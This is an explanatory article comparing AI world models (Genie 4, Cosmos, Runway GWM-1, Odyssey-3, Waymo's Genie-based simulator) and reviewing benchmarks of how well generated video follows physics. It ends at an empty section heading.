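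Nvidia makes the chips that much of the industry uses to train its models. It also offers Cosmos, a family of world models that developers can download and adapt. Cosmos is designed for what Nvidia calls *physical AI*, meaning robots, self-driving cars and other machines that act in the world. Ming-Yu Liu, a vice president at Nvidia's Cosmos laboratory, told Goldman that a world model is a "generative training facility", and compared it to the scene in *The Matrix* where the hero learns kung fu in a simulation.

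In much of the training that Cosmos supports, a developer runs a robot through a task in a conventional simulator, and a Cosmos model then redraws the recording to look real, perhaps with different lighting or a different kitchen. The shapes and movements stay the same. With 100 recorded grasps and 20 redrawn versions of each, the developer has 2,000 training clips. These can teach the robot to ignore the colour of the worktop, but they still contain only 100 ways of grasping a cup. The physics comes from the simulator and the world model changes only the appearance, so a mistake in simulated friction appears in all 20 versions.

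Cosmos also includes Cosmos Reason, which interprets physical scenes, and Cosmos Policy, which controls behaviour, according to The Asia Business Daily. Cosmos Policy is a video-prediction model trained further to output a robot's movements. This puts the world model inside the agent, so Nvidia sells both kinds of product that people call world models.

Liu mainly wants to teach robots new skills from a few examples and have them perform those skills reliably. He told Goldman that a "ChatGPT moment" for physical AI was near, meaning a sudden breakthrough in usefulness. This large claim about robots doesn't depend on AGI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has credited AGI to a different technology. According to a ZDNet Korea headline of 7 September 2026, he declared that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had opened the age of AGI. If he is right, OpenAI, which hardly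 features in reports of this race, has crossed the finish line that The Asia Business Daily described.

Nvidia also has less need to win than the others. It has invested in both World Labs and Runway, and Odyssey, a Californian start-up, ran an earlier world model on its chips, so Nvidia gains if any of them succeeds. It also faces more competition each month. Olson (2026) reported in *ChatGPT and Claude?* that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent all released world models within two weeks in April 2026. Tencent made its model, HY-World 2.0, open source. Olson saw the companies as pursuing different commercial strategies. This suits Nvidia because free models can create demand for its chips.

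### Runway's turn from film to simulation

Runway, a New York company, is known for its video generators for film-makers and advertisers. In December 2025 it introduced GWM-1, short for General World Model, in three versions. One generates places that a user can move through, another generates talking characters, and the third generates video of robots for training and testing their policies. Runway built all three on its video generator Gen-4.5 and trained them to respond to a user's input frame by frame.

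Of the products in this section, Runway's GWM-1 is the closest to Genie, because both stream images of an invented place to someone moving through it. GWM-1 has three versions, which accept different inputs. Camera movements control the places, speech controls the characters, and robot commands control the robot videos. Runway said it aimed to combine the versions into one model later.

Given that plan, "general" describes what Runway hopes to build. A model trained on how a face moves during speech may be no better at predicting how a gripper closes on a bottle. Runway could test this by training one model on all three kinds of data and checking whether it predicts robot movements better than the robot version does alone. An improvement would also support Google DeepMind's case, since Hassabis expects Google DeepMind's specialised models to improve when merged. Runway has described its aim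 as AI that understands the visual world and how it changes. Like World Labs' aim, this overlaps with AGI but is not the same.

### ByteDance and the headset

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, is building a world model for entertainment. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, is directing the work, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Lee Na-yeon (2026) in ZDNet Korea's *ByteDance founder takes charge of real-time world model*. The model builds on ByteDance's video generator, Seedance. ByteDance wants to let viewers of live streams, short dramas and games affect what they are watching, and to let users of its Pico headsets enter places that respond to their voices and movements. As of September 2026, it hoped to launch the model as early as October.

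The plan called for 20 frames a second with a delay of about 0.05 seconds. This is demanding for a generated world, since it leaves about one frame's time to respond to each movement. Genie 3 has slightly less time for each frame, but it appears on a flat screen. In a headset, the picture has to change when the user's head turns, and delays beyond about 0.02 seconds can make people feel sick. A headset can hide some of the delay by shifting the last picture it received, but that doesn't make a vase fall any sooner when the user reaches out to knock it over.

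ByteDance intends to do the heavy computing in its data centres so that people can use cheaper headsets. Lee notes that such technology could also be useful for robots and self-driving cars. However, the reported plans are for viewers and players, for whom a falling vase only needs to look convincing, even if it falls at the wrong speed.

### Odyssey moves from pictures to actions

Odyssey changed direction more than any of the others. Oliver Cameron and Jeff Hawke, who had both worked on self-driving cars, founded it to build models that learn physics, human behaviour and cause and effect from video. Its Odyssey 2 model needed one Nvidia H200 chip per user, and each chip can cost up to $40,000, Goldman reported.

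Those costs matter for Google DeepMind's argument about an unlimited supply of training worlds. If Genie needed as much hardware as Odyssey 2, 1,000 agents practising at the same time would occupy up to $40 million worth of chips. A conventional physics engine can simulate thousands of simple robots on one graphics chip. Google has not published Genie's cost per user, but running many worlds may be too expensive even if a model can generate any number of different ones.

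On 3 December 2026, Cameron presented Odyssey-3 at a conference held by Amazon's cloud computing business. Han Jeong-ho (2026), reporting from the event in ZDNet Korea's *One AI model for robots and self-driving cars*, wrote that the model takes in what a robot sees and predicts the actions that will complete a task. One robot arm told to turn on a lamp plugged it in before pressing the switch. Odyssey had trained the model for such tasks with a few hours of examples. Cameron said that the model also worked on a humanoid robot, and that a single researcher had used it to develop self-driving for Indian roads with 25 hours of driving data. Conventional systems, he said, learn from hundreds of thousands of hours and still struggle with surprises.

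A world model could plausibly save this much data. If it has already learned from ordinary video how cars, cables and people move, it needs the robot's own recordings mainly to learn what each motor command does. The world model in Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 similarly needed few recorded actions. But Han's report gives no success rates for the lamp or the driving, and one good attempt is enough for an impressive demonstration. The report therefore doesn't show whether the car can cope with nearly everything it meets on an Indian road, as it would have to.

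Odyssey says it has licensed the model to more than ten companies in two months. It also reports 3.5 times better performance per dollar after tuning its system for Amazon's Trainium3 chips. Both figures are signs of a growing business, though some of the licences may be for trials.

If Odyssey-3 works as described, it supports part of the case for world models as a route to more capable agents, but it offers much less support for Genie's role in that case. Odyssey's robots learned from recordings of tasks and used the model to decide what to do, and Han's report doesn't mention practice in generated worlds. Like Cosmos Policy, this approach gets from video to action in a way that could bypass products like Genie.

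### Nobody agrees on how to measure the lead

The table compares the main systems in late 2026. It leaves out xAI, whose reported plans are too vague to classify. The Genie 4 entry includes the sound that Hadsell and colleagues announced in October and the two-minute limit that Raphael Kahan (2026) reported in ynet's *Like in The Matrix, only for real*.

| System | Output | How long a world lasts | Main use | Status |
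|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 4 | Streamed video with sound | Two minutes | Exploration, agent training | Selected testers |
| Marble | 3D scene | As long as the user keeps the file | Design, games, simulation | Public since November 2025 |
| Atlas | Video or 3D scene | One minute of video; 3D files last | Reconstruction, film, simulation | Early access |
| Tesla's simulator | Camera data | One simulated drive | Testing cars and robots | Used inside Tesla |
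| Cosmos | Video; robot actions | One clip | Training robots and cars | Open to developers |
| Runway GWM-1 | Streamed video | One session | Exploration, characters, robot data | Introduced December 2025 |
| ByteDance's model | Streamed video for headsets | Not reported | Live streams, drama, games | Launch planned for October or later |
| Odyssey-3 | Robot actions | Does not apply | Controlling robots and cars | Licensed to over ten companies |

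Marble, Genie and Odyssey-3 produce different kinds of output, and there is no way to convert a score for one into a score for another. Given a cup near the edge of a table, Marble would return the shape of the cup and the table, which an engineer could score in millimetres. Genie would show the cup falling if the user bumped the table, and the engineer could score how closely the fall matched a real one. Odyssey-3 would move a robot's arm to pick the cup up, and the score would be how often the cup ended up safe.

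Even among products that do the same job, rankings can depend on how much each ability counts, as Genie 3's strong memory and weaker control in WorldRoamBench suggest. For example, if one model scored 90 for memory and 50 for control, and a rival scored 60 and 75, the first would win on a plain average, by 70 to 67.5. If control counted twice as much as memory, the rival would win by 70 to about 63. A film-maker might reasonably prefer the first weighting and a robot developer the second.

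Funding doesn't settle whether world models are a step toward AGI either. World Labs and AMI Labs have each raised about the same amount for opposite approaches. World Labs generates detailed scenes, while AMI Labs tries to avoid generating pictures at all. Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) refers to a "category labeled 'world models'", and that label is useful to a company looking for investors. Large investments show that people expect some of these products to sell, which they could do without bringing AGI any closer.

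Researchers could at least compare how useful these models are for training agents by extending the missing Genie experiment to its rivals. They would train the same robot policy separately in Genie, Cosmos, Runway's model and a Marble scene connected to a physics engine, with equal computing time in each, and then test each version in a real kitchen. ByteDance's model might come last in such a test and still attract the most users.

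## From Waymo's simulator to Genie 4, February to December 2026

Eight days after Project Genie opened, the self-driving company Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Genie 3. Waymo's cars drive on public roads every day, so the company can compare at least part of its generated world with the real one. Agents that practise in an invented sweet shop can't check what they learned in this way, because there is no real version of the shop.

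### Teaching Genie 3 to measure distance

Waymo needs simulation because its cars rarely meet the most dangerous situations. By February 2026, its driving software, the Waymo Driver, had covered nearly 200 million miles on real roads with nobody at the wheel, and billions more in simulation. Waymo says most of the industry's simulation models are trained only on road recordings, so they have little basis for simulating events the cars have never encountered. An Ars Technica report carried in TagTeam's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* makes the same point about the data companies use to train the cars themselves.

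Genie 3 had learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, which presumably included plenty of snow, floods and elephants. But it produced only pictures, and Waymo's cars also use *lidar*, a sensor that sends out pulses of laser light and times their echoes. If an echo returns after a time $t$, the distance to the object is

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. An elephant 30 metres ahead returns an echo after 200 billionths of a second. A camera gives no such measurement: a toy elephant near the lens and a real one farther off can fill the same part of the picture.

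Waymo therefore trained Genie 3 further to generate lidar readings in the format of Waymo's own sensors, along with the camera images. The company has not described the training data, but its cars record from both sensors at once, which would supply a very large number of matched examples.

Those examples would mostly show cars, cyclists and buildings. Waymo can check generated lidar of a lorry against real recordings of lorries, but it probably has few recordings of elephants, or of pedestrians dressed as a T-rex, another of its demonstrations. The generated readings for these are harder to check, though they may still be good, since a model that has learned an elephant's shape from video can estimate roughly where the laser would hit it.

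### Three ways to change a drive

Suppose a Waymo car stopped at a narrow junction to let a cyclist through, and engineers want to know whether it could safely have gone first. Waymo's simulator lets them change the scene in three ways:

- With *driving action control*, they send the car forward instead of stopping it, and the model generates what its sensors would have recorded.
- With *scene layout control*, they alter the road, the traffic lights or what other road users do. The cyclist could arrive two seconds earlier.
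- With *language control*, they type a description, such as snow at night. They can also use text to create an entire scene.

Engineers could already replay a drive from a new position by rebuilding the scene from its recordings, for example as Gaussian splats. According to Waymo, such reconstructions break down when the new route strays too far from the original, because the cameras never recorded what the car would now see. Waymo's world model fills the gap with something plausible. If a parked van hid part of the pavement in the original drive, the model might put a child behind it or leave the pavement empty, and the test result would depend on which version it generated. Engineers would have to run the scene many times to learn how the Driver handles the different versions.

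The layout control also helps Waymo work around one of Genie 3's weaknesses. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had warned that Genie 3 could not accurately simulate several independent agents in one world, and a street has many. Waymo's engineers can script what the cyclist does. But a real cyclist would react to the car, and Waymo has not explained how much its scripted road users react.

Waymo can also turn ordinary dashcam or phone video into a simulation with lidar. Its examples come from Norway, Death Valley and Arches National Park in Utah. Waymo considers this the most realistic and factual use of the model, because the scene follows actual footage. For scenes that take longer to play out, such as two cars negotiating a narrow lane, the company built a version that needs far less computing power.

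### Whether it made the cars drive better

Waymo published recordings of these simulations but no measurement of their effect on driving. It did not report how many mistakes the simulator had revealed, how often a simulated failure matched a real one, or whether software trained in the simulator drove better than software that was not. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo expects the collaboration to help it expand to more markets.

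Developers simulate rare events because cars seldom meet them on the road, but for the same reason the cars' road record could not easily show whether the practice helped. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about 20 times in 200 million miles. If practice in the simulator cut the failure rate from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, the expected number of failures would fall from two to one, a difference that could easily be luck.

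Staging a few of the events on a closed track would be a better check. One of Waymo's demonstrations shows a car ahead with furniture balanced on its roof. Engineers could load a real car the same way, let the furniture fall, and see whether the Driver reacts as it did in simulation. The Gemini Robotics Team's results are more convincing because it rebuilt two hazardous scenes with props.

Even without such a check, Waymo's decision somewhat supports Google DeepMind's second claim, that generated worlds are a good place to train and test agents. Waymo's engineers had simulated billions of miles of driving, and they thought Genie 3 was worth building on. The support is limited because Waymo and Google belong to the same parent company, and because Waymo had to add the sensor and the controls that make the simulator useful for driving. The agent also does only one job, so making a robotaxi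 safer would be valuable but would not be a step toward general AI.

### Real streets for subscribers

The public app changed more slowly. In *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips*, published on 3 March, McHugh-Johnson (2026) wrote that the app was still open only to subscribers in the United States, with plans to expand. Google later offered the app everywhere it sells the Ultra plan. It also connected the app to Street View, Google's collection of street-level photographs, so that users could simulate real places.

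Street View makes a generated world look like a particular street, but much of that street is missing from the photographs. They show the fronts of buildings from the road on the day the camera passed. If a user walks into a courtyard that no camera entered, Genie has to invent it. A tourist may not care, but this matters to someone testing a delivery robot, because the robot could learn a short cut that doesn't exist. The photographs also contain no movement, so traffic and pedestrians have to come from what the model learned elsewhere. Waymo's dashcam conversion starts with more information because video shows how things moved as well as where they were.

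### Sound and live instructions in Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 as a research preview for selected testers. On 18 November, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers. らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026), a Japanese news report that quotes the announcement, adds that subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan could join a waiting list. The update also added a gallery of users' worlds and an agent that helps people design their own, and it improved Genie 3.

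Google published *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) a day later. The API, which lets other programs use Genie 4, offers worlds with sound and real-time controls at 720p, the same picture height as Genie 3. If outside researchers can send those controls from their own software, they can put their own agents into Genie's worlds and then test them elsewhere, which is the experiment Google DeepMind has not published.

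Google has not disclosed how Genie 4 works inside, but its inputs and outputs fit a longer version of the formula for a world model. With $x$ for pictures, $u$ for sound, $a$ for movements and $c$ for text instructions, it estimates

$$P(x_{t+1}, u_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\ u_1,\dots,u_t,\ a_1,\dots,a_t,\ c_1,\dots,c_t).$$

The sound, $u$, is new. Genie 4 generates background noise without being asked, and characters can talk to one another or to the user. The announcement describes audio that "adapts as the scene unfolds". An agent could use the sound to learn about things it can't see, such as a van reversing behind it. This would help only if the sound came from the right direction at the right moment, and Google lists the accuracy of real-time audio as an unsolved problem.

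Users can change the text, $c$, at any moment by typing an instruction to bring in a storm, add a person or move the camera. Subscribers could not do this before. Google had shown typed events in Genie 3 in August 2025 but then left them out of the app, so this is a smaller advance over the earlier model than over the earlier product.

### Gemini writes the script

Genie 4 also relies on other Google models. On its Genie 4 product page, Google DeepMind credits Gemini Omni with anchoring the simulation "in real-world appearance and behavior". Gangwar groups Gemini Omni with Google's tools for generating video and images. The company does not explain whether Genie 4 is a further-trained version of Gemini Omni or uses it in some other way.

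Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, plans events. According to Gangwar, if a user asks for a waiter to drop a tray and the diners to applaud, Gemini breaks the request into steps: the waiter comes in and stumbles, the glasses fall, and the diners turn round and clap. Gemini monitors the scene as Genie generates it, so that the diners don't clap before the glasses fall. If the user interrupts by asking for a power cut, Gemini revises the remaining steps. In the formula, some of the instructions $c$ now come from Gemini instead of the user.

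This arrangement could make up for Genie's short memory. A written note that the keys are in the blue drawer can be kept indefinitely, whereas Genie 3's memory of the drawer faded after about a minute. In a briefing quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026), Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, predicted "hybrid world models" in which Gemini writes code and text while Genie turns them into a simulation. The code could store where a cup is and whether a door is open, as a game engine does. This would restore some of the explicit structure that Genie was notable for doing without.

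A planner is more useful for making films than for training agents. If the script calls for a waiter to drop a tray, Gemini tries to make him drop it. When an agent is learning to open a drawer, the same help could make the drawer open after a clumsy pull that would fail in reality, and the agent would get credit for a success that Gemini produced. A planner used for training would have to control the surroundings without changing the results of the agent's actions.

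Google describes knowledge flowing from Gemini to Genie in Genie 4. In 2025, Demis Hassabis had expected the reverse, with Genie's knowledge of the physical world flowing into a general system like Gemini.

### The limits, and how long a world lasts

On the same page, Google DeepMind lists six limitations of Genie 4. Four of them were already on its list for Genie 3.

| Limitation | Genie 3, August 2025 | Genie 4, late 2026 |
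|---|---|---|
| The agent can perform few actions itself | Listed | Not listed |
| Several independent agents are hard to simulate | Listed | Listed |
| Real places are not exact | Listed | Listed |
| Text is often illegible unless the user's description includes it | Listed | Listed |
| Sessions are short | A few minutes | Around a minute |
| Objects and details drift | Not listed | Listed |
| Sound may be inaccurate | No sound | Listed |

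The first row suggests progress on the range of actions, which matters a great deal for training robots. But in the recordings that Google published with Genie 4, people used a keyboard and mouse to move and aim the camera, and typed text for everything else. An agent using the same controls could make a hand pick up a cup by describing the action, so it would not practise grasping.

Genie 3 worlds drifted too, so the new entry for drift may only describe an old problem more frankly. According to Google, drift in Genie 4 becomes more noticeable in longer sessions, when the user moves through the scene, and after several complex edits. Gemini writes the most instructions for complex events. If those instructions disturb the scene as much as a user's edits do, the most complex events will also be the least stable.

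The figures for session length conflict. Google's product page lists "around a minute" of continuous interaction. TechCrunch, as quoted on Slashdot, and Gangwar both reported that Genie 4 could keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes. *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026), gen-ai.news' summary of a report in The Verge, gives two minutes as the maximum length of the whole experience. These could be separate measurements, but a scene can't stay consistent for longer than the session lasts.

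The press reports date from the last week of October, when only testers had access, and two minutes was the most that reporters were led to expect from the preview. Google has since revised its product page to mention access for subscribers and through the API, and the page still gives a limit of about a minute. One minute is therefore the better figure for the released model. Google may have overlooked an old line when it revised the page, so longer sessions could be possible, but one minute is the safer length for developers to plan for.

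Both figures are shorter than the "few minutes" that Google DeepMind announced for Genie 3. Reporters who wrote that Genie 4 had doubled its predecessor's limit were comparing it with the one-minute sessions in the public app. Sessions this short prevent agents from practising most household jobs from start to finish. Cooking pasta, for example, takes about ten minutes. A developer could split it into ten sessions and start each from the last frame of the previous one, but anything out of view in that frame, such as the salt in a closed cupboard, would be lost unless something else recorded it.

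### A robot that follows captions

Google DeepMind also showed an experiment that combines Genie 4 with its robotics work. The general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates video of a robot carrying them out. The company describes the result as "an infinite playground for robotics simulations".

The demonstration shows that Argon can break a task into steps and that Genie can draw them in order. A developer could use both abilities to generate videos of tasks that no robot has attempted, and perhaps train a robot to imitate them.

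It does not test whether the plan would work. A real robot needs commands for its motors, such as how far to turn each joint and how tightly to close the gripper, and a caption contains none of these. Suppose one step is to lift a mug by its handle, but the robot's fingers are 3 centimetres thick and the gap in the handle is 2 centimetres wide. The caption gives neither measurement. Genie will probably show the robot lifting the mug anyway, because that is what the text describes.

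A test is informative only if bad plans fail it more often than good ones. Imagine that half of all plans are good, and that Genie shows a successful lift for 95 per cent of good plans and 90 per cent of bad ones. After watching a success, a developer should put the chance that the plan is good at

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 0.51,$$

which is hardly better than the 0.5 they started with. These numbers are invented, and Google has published no real ones. If Genie showed success for only 20 per cent of bad plans, the chance would rise to about 0.83, and the video would be worth watching.

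Another example on the same product page gives reason to suspect that Genie favours the text. The prompt describes a robot arm dispensing liquid into a laboratory plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". Google presents this as a complex event with plausible cause and effect, but pipetting liquid into a plate does not normally make sparks. Artists want a model that follows such a prompt, but robot developers want one that shows what would physically happen, even when the prompt describes something else.

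The older study with the video generator Veo was a much stronger test, because the simulator received planned arm positions instead of captions and the Gemini Robotics Team checked its predictions on a real robot. Google has not reported any comparison between Genie 4 and a real robot, or any policy trained in Genie 4's worlds.

### How the wording about AGI changed

Google DeepMind has linked Genie to AGI in three main public statements since August 2025.

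| | August 2025, Genie 3 | January 2026, Project Genie | Late 2026, Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to AGI | World models are "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" | AGI "requires systems that navigate the diversity of the real world" | Being able to explore realistic worlds in "unlimited" variety is "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" |
| Reason given | Agents can train in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments" | Genie 3 was developed to meet this challenge | None in the same sentence |
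| Physical world | Not in the AGI sentence | A requirement for AGI | Training and testing bring agents closer to "successful deployment in the physical world" |

The stepping-stone phrase and the word "unlimited" have both remained in use. Parker-Holder and Fruchter used the stepping-stone phrase in the abstract of a keynote at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in late 2025, where they introduced it with "We believe". Some press coverage has been less careful. IBTimes UK's *Genie 3 Is Here* said that Google DeepMind considers world models essential for reaching AGI, just before quoting the stepping-stone sentence. 9to5Google's *Google rolling out ‘Project Genie’ to generate playable worlds* repeated the January statement about what AGI requires without attributing it to the company, so it reads as an accepted fact.

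In the version for Genie 4, Google describes the ability to explore realistic environments as the stepping stone, rather than the world model itself. It doesn't specify whether people or agents do the exploring. The argument about training is now in a separate sentence, which ends by mentioning machines working in the physical world instead of AGI. Google now calls the environments "realistic" and "truer-to-life" instead of "rich", and mentions testing alongside training, which fits how Waymo and the Gemini Robotics Team have used generated worlds.

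The new promise is easier to check than the old one, because people can test whether a robot does its job in a real kitchen. The new promise also depends more on accurate physics. An agent might learn to explore or follow instructions in a world where liquids make sparks, but it could not safely learn to handle a pipette there.

Google reported one experiment in which an agent, SIMA 2, improved by practising in Genie 3, but has published nothing similar for Genie 4. Under "Future applications", the product page lists worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills, in the same sentence as film-making, interactive learning and spatial design.

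## How well generated worlds follow physics

What an agent learns in a generated world helps elsewhere only if that world behaves like the real one. Watching the videos isn't enough to tell, because a model could generate a convincing video of a falling cup either by applying a general rule about falling or by copying the many falling cups in its training data. Researchers therefore test models in situations unlike the training data, where the two methods give different results.

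### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran an early, tightly controlled test of this kind in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They used a simple 2D simulator to make videos of coloured balls that rolled at a constant speed, collided or fell in an arc, and trained video generators from scratch on up to three million of these videos. They then gave each generator the first three frames of a new video, enough to work out a ball's speed, and had it generate the rest.

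When the balls' speeds and sizes were within the training range, the generators reproduced their motion almost perfectly. For a ball rolling at a constant speed, the best average error was 0.012 in the simulator's units, and the measuring method alone accounts for an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the same generator's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the error. As the training set grew from 30,000 videos to 300,000 and then 3 million, a mid-sized generator's error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

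Kang and colleagues concluded from these mistakes that the generators imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule. A generator that had trained only on fast balls tended to speed up a slow one. If its training videos also included mirror images, in which the balls moved the other way, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. Colour counted most towards similarity, followed by size, speed and shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator given a blue ball turned it into a square, and the team saw no exceptions in 1,400 tests of this kind.

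The study found a more encouraging result in a second set of videos, in which four objects chosen from eight types fell and hit one another. When a generator had trained on 6 combinations of objects, people judged 67 per cent of its videos of new combinations physically implausible. That fell to 10 per cent after training on 60 combinations, with ten times as many videos. Most everyday scenes recombine familiar things, so a model trained on a huge video collection might get them right without learning any general physical law. Simulating a robot in training is harder because the robot tries clumsy actions that people rarely film.

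### Realistic videos of impossible events

Google DeepMind researchers helped build Physics-IQ, a test that uses real footage. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes its 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, each filmed twice from three angles. A model received either the first three seconds or a single frame, and had to generate the next five seconds.

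The score depends mainly on where and when things move. One part of it is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ is the area in which something moves in the real video and $B$ is the same for the generated one. If each video has movement in 10 squares of a grid and 5 of those squares are the same, the result is 5/15, or 0.33. Two real recordings of one experiment don't match perfectly either, so the team set the overall score to 100 for that level of agreement.

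The best system, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked to pick the generated video from a pair, was right 55.6 per cent of the time with Sora's, hardly better than guessing. Sora lost some points for cutting to new camera angles, which has little to do with physics. Runway's Gen 3 made a more revealing mistake with an experiment in which a burning match goes into a glass of water and goes out. In Gen 3's version, a candle appears from nowhere and the match lights it.

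Newer models have long since replaced these, and the test itself needed repairs. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), which involved two of the test's original authors, refined 57.6 per cent of its samples. The new version ranked six models in a noticeably different order, with a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 would mean the same order. That is equivalent to about 4 of the 15 possible pairs of models changing places, so a small lead on such a test is weak evidence that one model follows physics better than another.

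*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) makes a more optimistic case, based mainly on Google's Veo 3. "Zero-shot" means that a model attempts a task it wasn't trained for. The researchers described each task in a prompt and examined the resulting eight-second video. They argue that success with any sufficiently capable model is enough to support the claim in the title. This is a reasonable way to show that video models can do a task, but an agent training in a generated world needs objects to move correctly nearly every time.

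Veo also uses a language model to rewrite each prompt, and the paper acknowledges that some solutions probably come from that language model. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises a similar doubt about a video of a falling apple, because the video model may have predicted the fall or the prompt may have described it. The same doubt applies to Genie 4 when Gemini writes its instructions.

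### Predicting an orbit without Newton's law

Accurate predictions do not prove that a model has learned the law behind them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same force explains falling apples and tides.

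Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns Newton's law when it learns to predict the motion of planets. Their model accurately predicted planets' positions in simulated solar systems, even ones it had not seen. The team then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model already relied on Newton's law, but the forces it gave were wrong. The formula that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed depending on which data the team used.

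The difference matters for agents because they constantly disturb the things around them. An ellipse gives the planet's path as long as nothing disturbs it, but it can't be used to predict how a passing star would change that path.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the transformer's design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer started out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. They also added noise to the past positions in the training data, so that the transformer learned to cope with small errors in its own earlier predictions. Finally, they shortened its memory. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives a planet's next position from its last two:

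$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third adds the pull of the sun, whose strength depends on $GM$. A transformer could fit an ellipse to all the past positions and continue the curve if it had a long memory, but when it was limited to the most recent positions, it learned to represent the force.

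This could be a problem for Genie, which needs a long memory to keep a room the same when the user looks away. A planet moving in two dimensions is much simpler than a video, so the result may not carry over to Genie. If it does, a design that is good at remembering places could be worse at learning forces.

### A law learned from pictures

The best evidence that video models can learn a physical law comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (November 2026). Li, Wang and colleagues further trained six existing video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training rewarded the models only for matching the videos and included no equations of motion.

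The team then tested a detail that is easy to miss. A pendulum takes slightly longer over a wide swing than over a narrow one. If $\theta_0$ is the angle of release in radians and $T_n$ is the time for a very small swing, then

$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right).$$

A swing released at 60 degrees takes 7.1 per cent longer than one released at 10 degrees. This effect made up less than 1 per cent of the motion in the training videos, measured by squared distance, so a model could have ignored it and still matched the videos almost as well. Yet five of the six models reproduced it when given two seconds of an earlier swing.

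Given only a still picture of a lamp at 60 degrees, just one model, Wan, made it swing properly, in three of four attempts. Another, Hunyuan, left the lamp frozen in the air, although it had the second-lowest error on ordinary earthquake videos. Hunyuan had learned how a pendulum moves but could not predict from one picture that the lamp was about to fall. An average accuracy score would hide this kind of failure, which is relevant to Project Genie because its sessions start from a single image.

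Before the extra training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. The study therefore shows what a video model can learn from a few thousand well-chosen examples of one system, but it gives no reason to assume that a general model has already learned the same law from the internet.

### Project Genie beside a physics engine

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested Google's own system. For *WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of California San Diego and the game-engine company Unity built nine scenes in Unity. They sent matching actions to the engine and to Project Genie, which ran on Genie 3 at the time, and compared the results. Unity has an interest in the outcome, since its shares fell sharply after Project Genie opened. But the team published its code and scored Unity's videos to check how often its measuring methods were wrong.

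In one scene, a ball rolls into an obstacle, which topples and sets off a cascade. An AI judge found the complete chain in 3 of Genie's 15 runs, compared with 13 of 15 for Unity. On questions about single stages, such as why the ball starts to move, the judge was right 90 per cent of the time with Genie's videos. If each of the four stages worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 66 per cent of the time, but the judge found it in only 20 per cent of Genie's runs. Fifteen runs is a small sample, but even the top of the statistical range, 48 per cent, is well below 66 per cent. Genie seems to be better at generating each event than at making one event cause the next.

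Other scenes produced different errors:

- On a billiard table, momentum and energy were wrong by about 27 per cent on average. The same method found an error of about 5 per cent in Unity's videos.
- A racing car took the turn it was told to take but finished more than 9 metres from the right place.
- In a scene with several objects, their shadows implied suns in directions about 66 degrees apart.
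- Small camera movements in the billiard scene gave a score of 76 out of 100 for keeping a character recognisable. After a full turn of the camera, the score was 30. In another scene it fell only from 99.9 to 85.

How well Genie followed commands also varied between scenes. In one, it moved a ball almost exactly in the requested direction, and in another, it moved one mostly the wrong way.

*WorldRoamBench* compares Genie 3 with its competitors, and Genie 3 looks much stronger here. In first-person view, it scored 61.5 out of 100 for mechanics, which covers whether walls stop the user, objects deform sensibly and things fall. Alibaba's Happy Oyster scored 45.5, and none of the ten open models reached 8. Alibaba staff, who had no reason to favour Google, helped write the benchmark. Still, the leading model failed about two in five of these basic tests.

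Genie 3 was less likely to let the user pass through a wall when the picture showed something in the user's hand, such as a cup or a weapon, although a real wall would stop the user either way. In video games, a visible hand usually means that the view belongs to a character with a body, while a view without one may belong to a free-floating camera that can go anywhere. If Genie learned the difference from such footage, it was copying similar cases, as Kang's generators did with coloured balls.

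### How small errors add up

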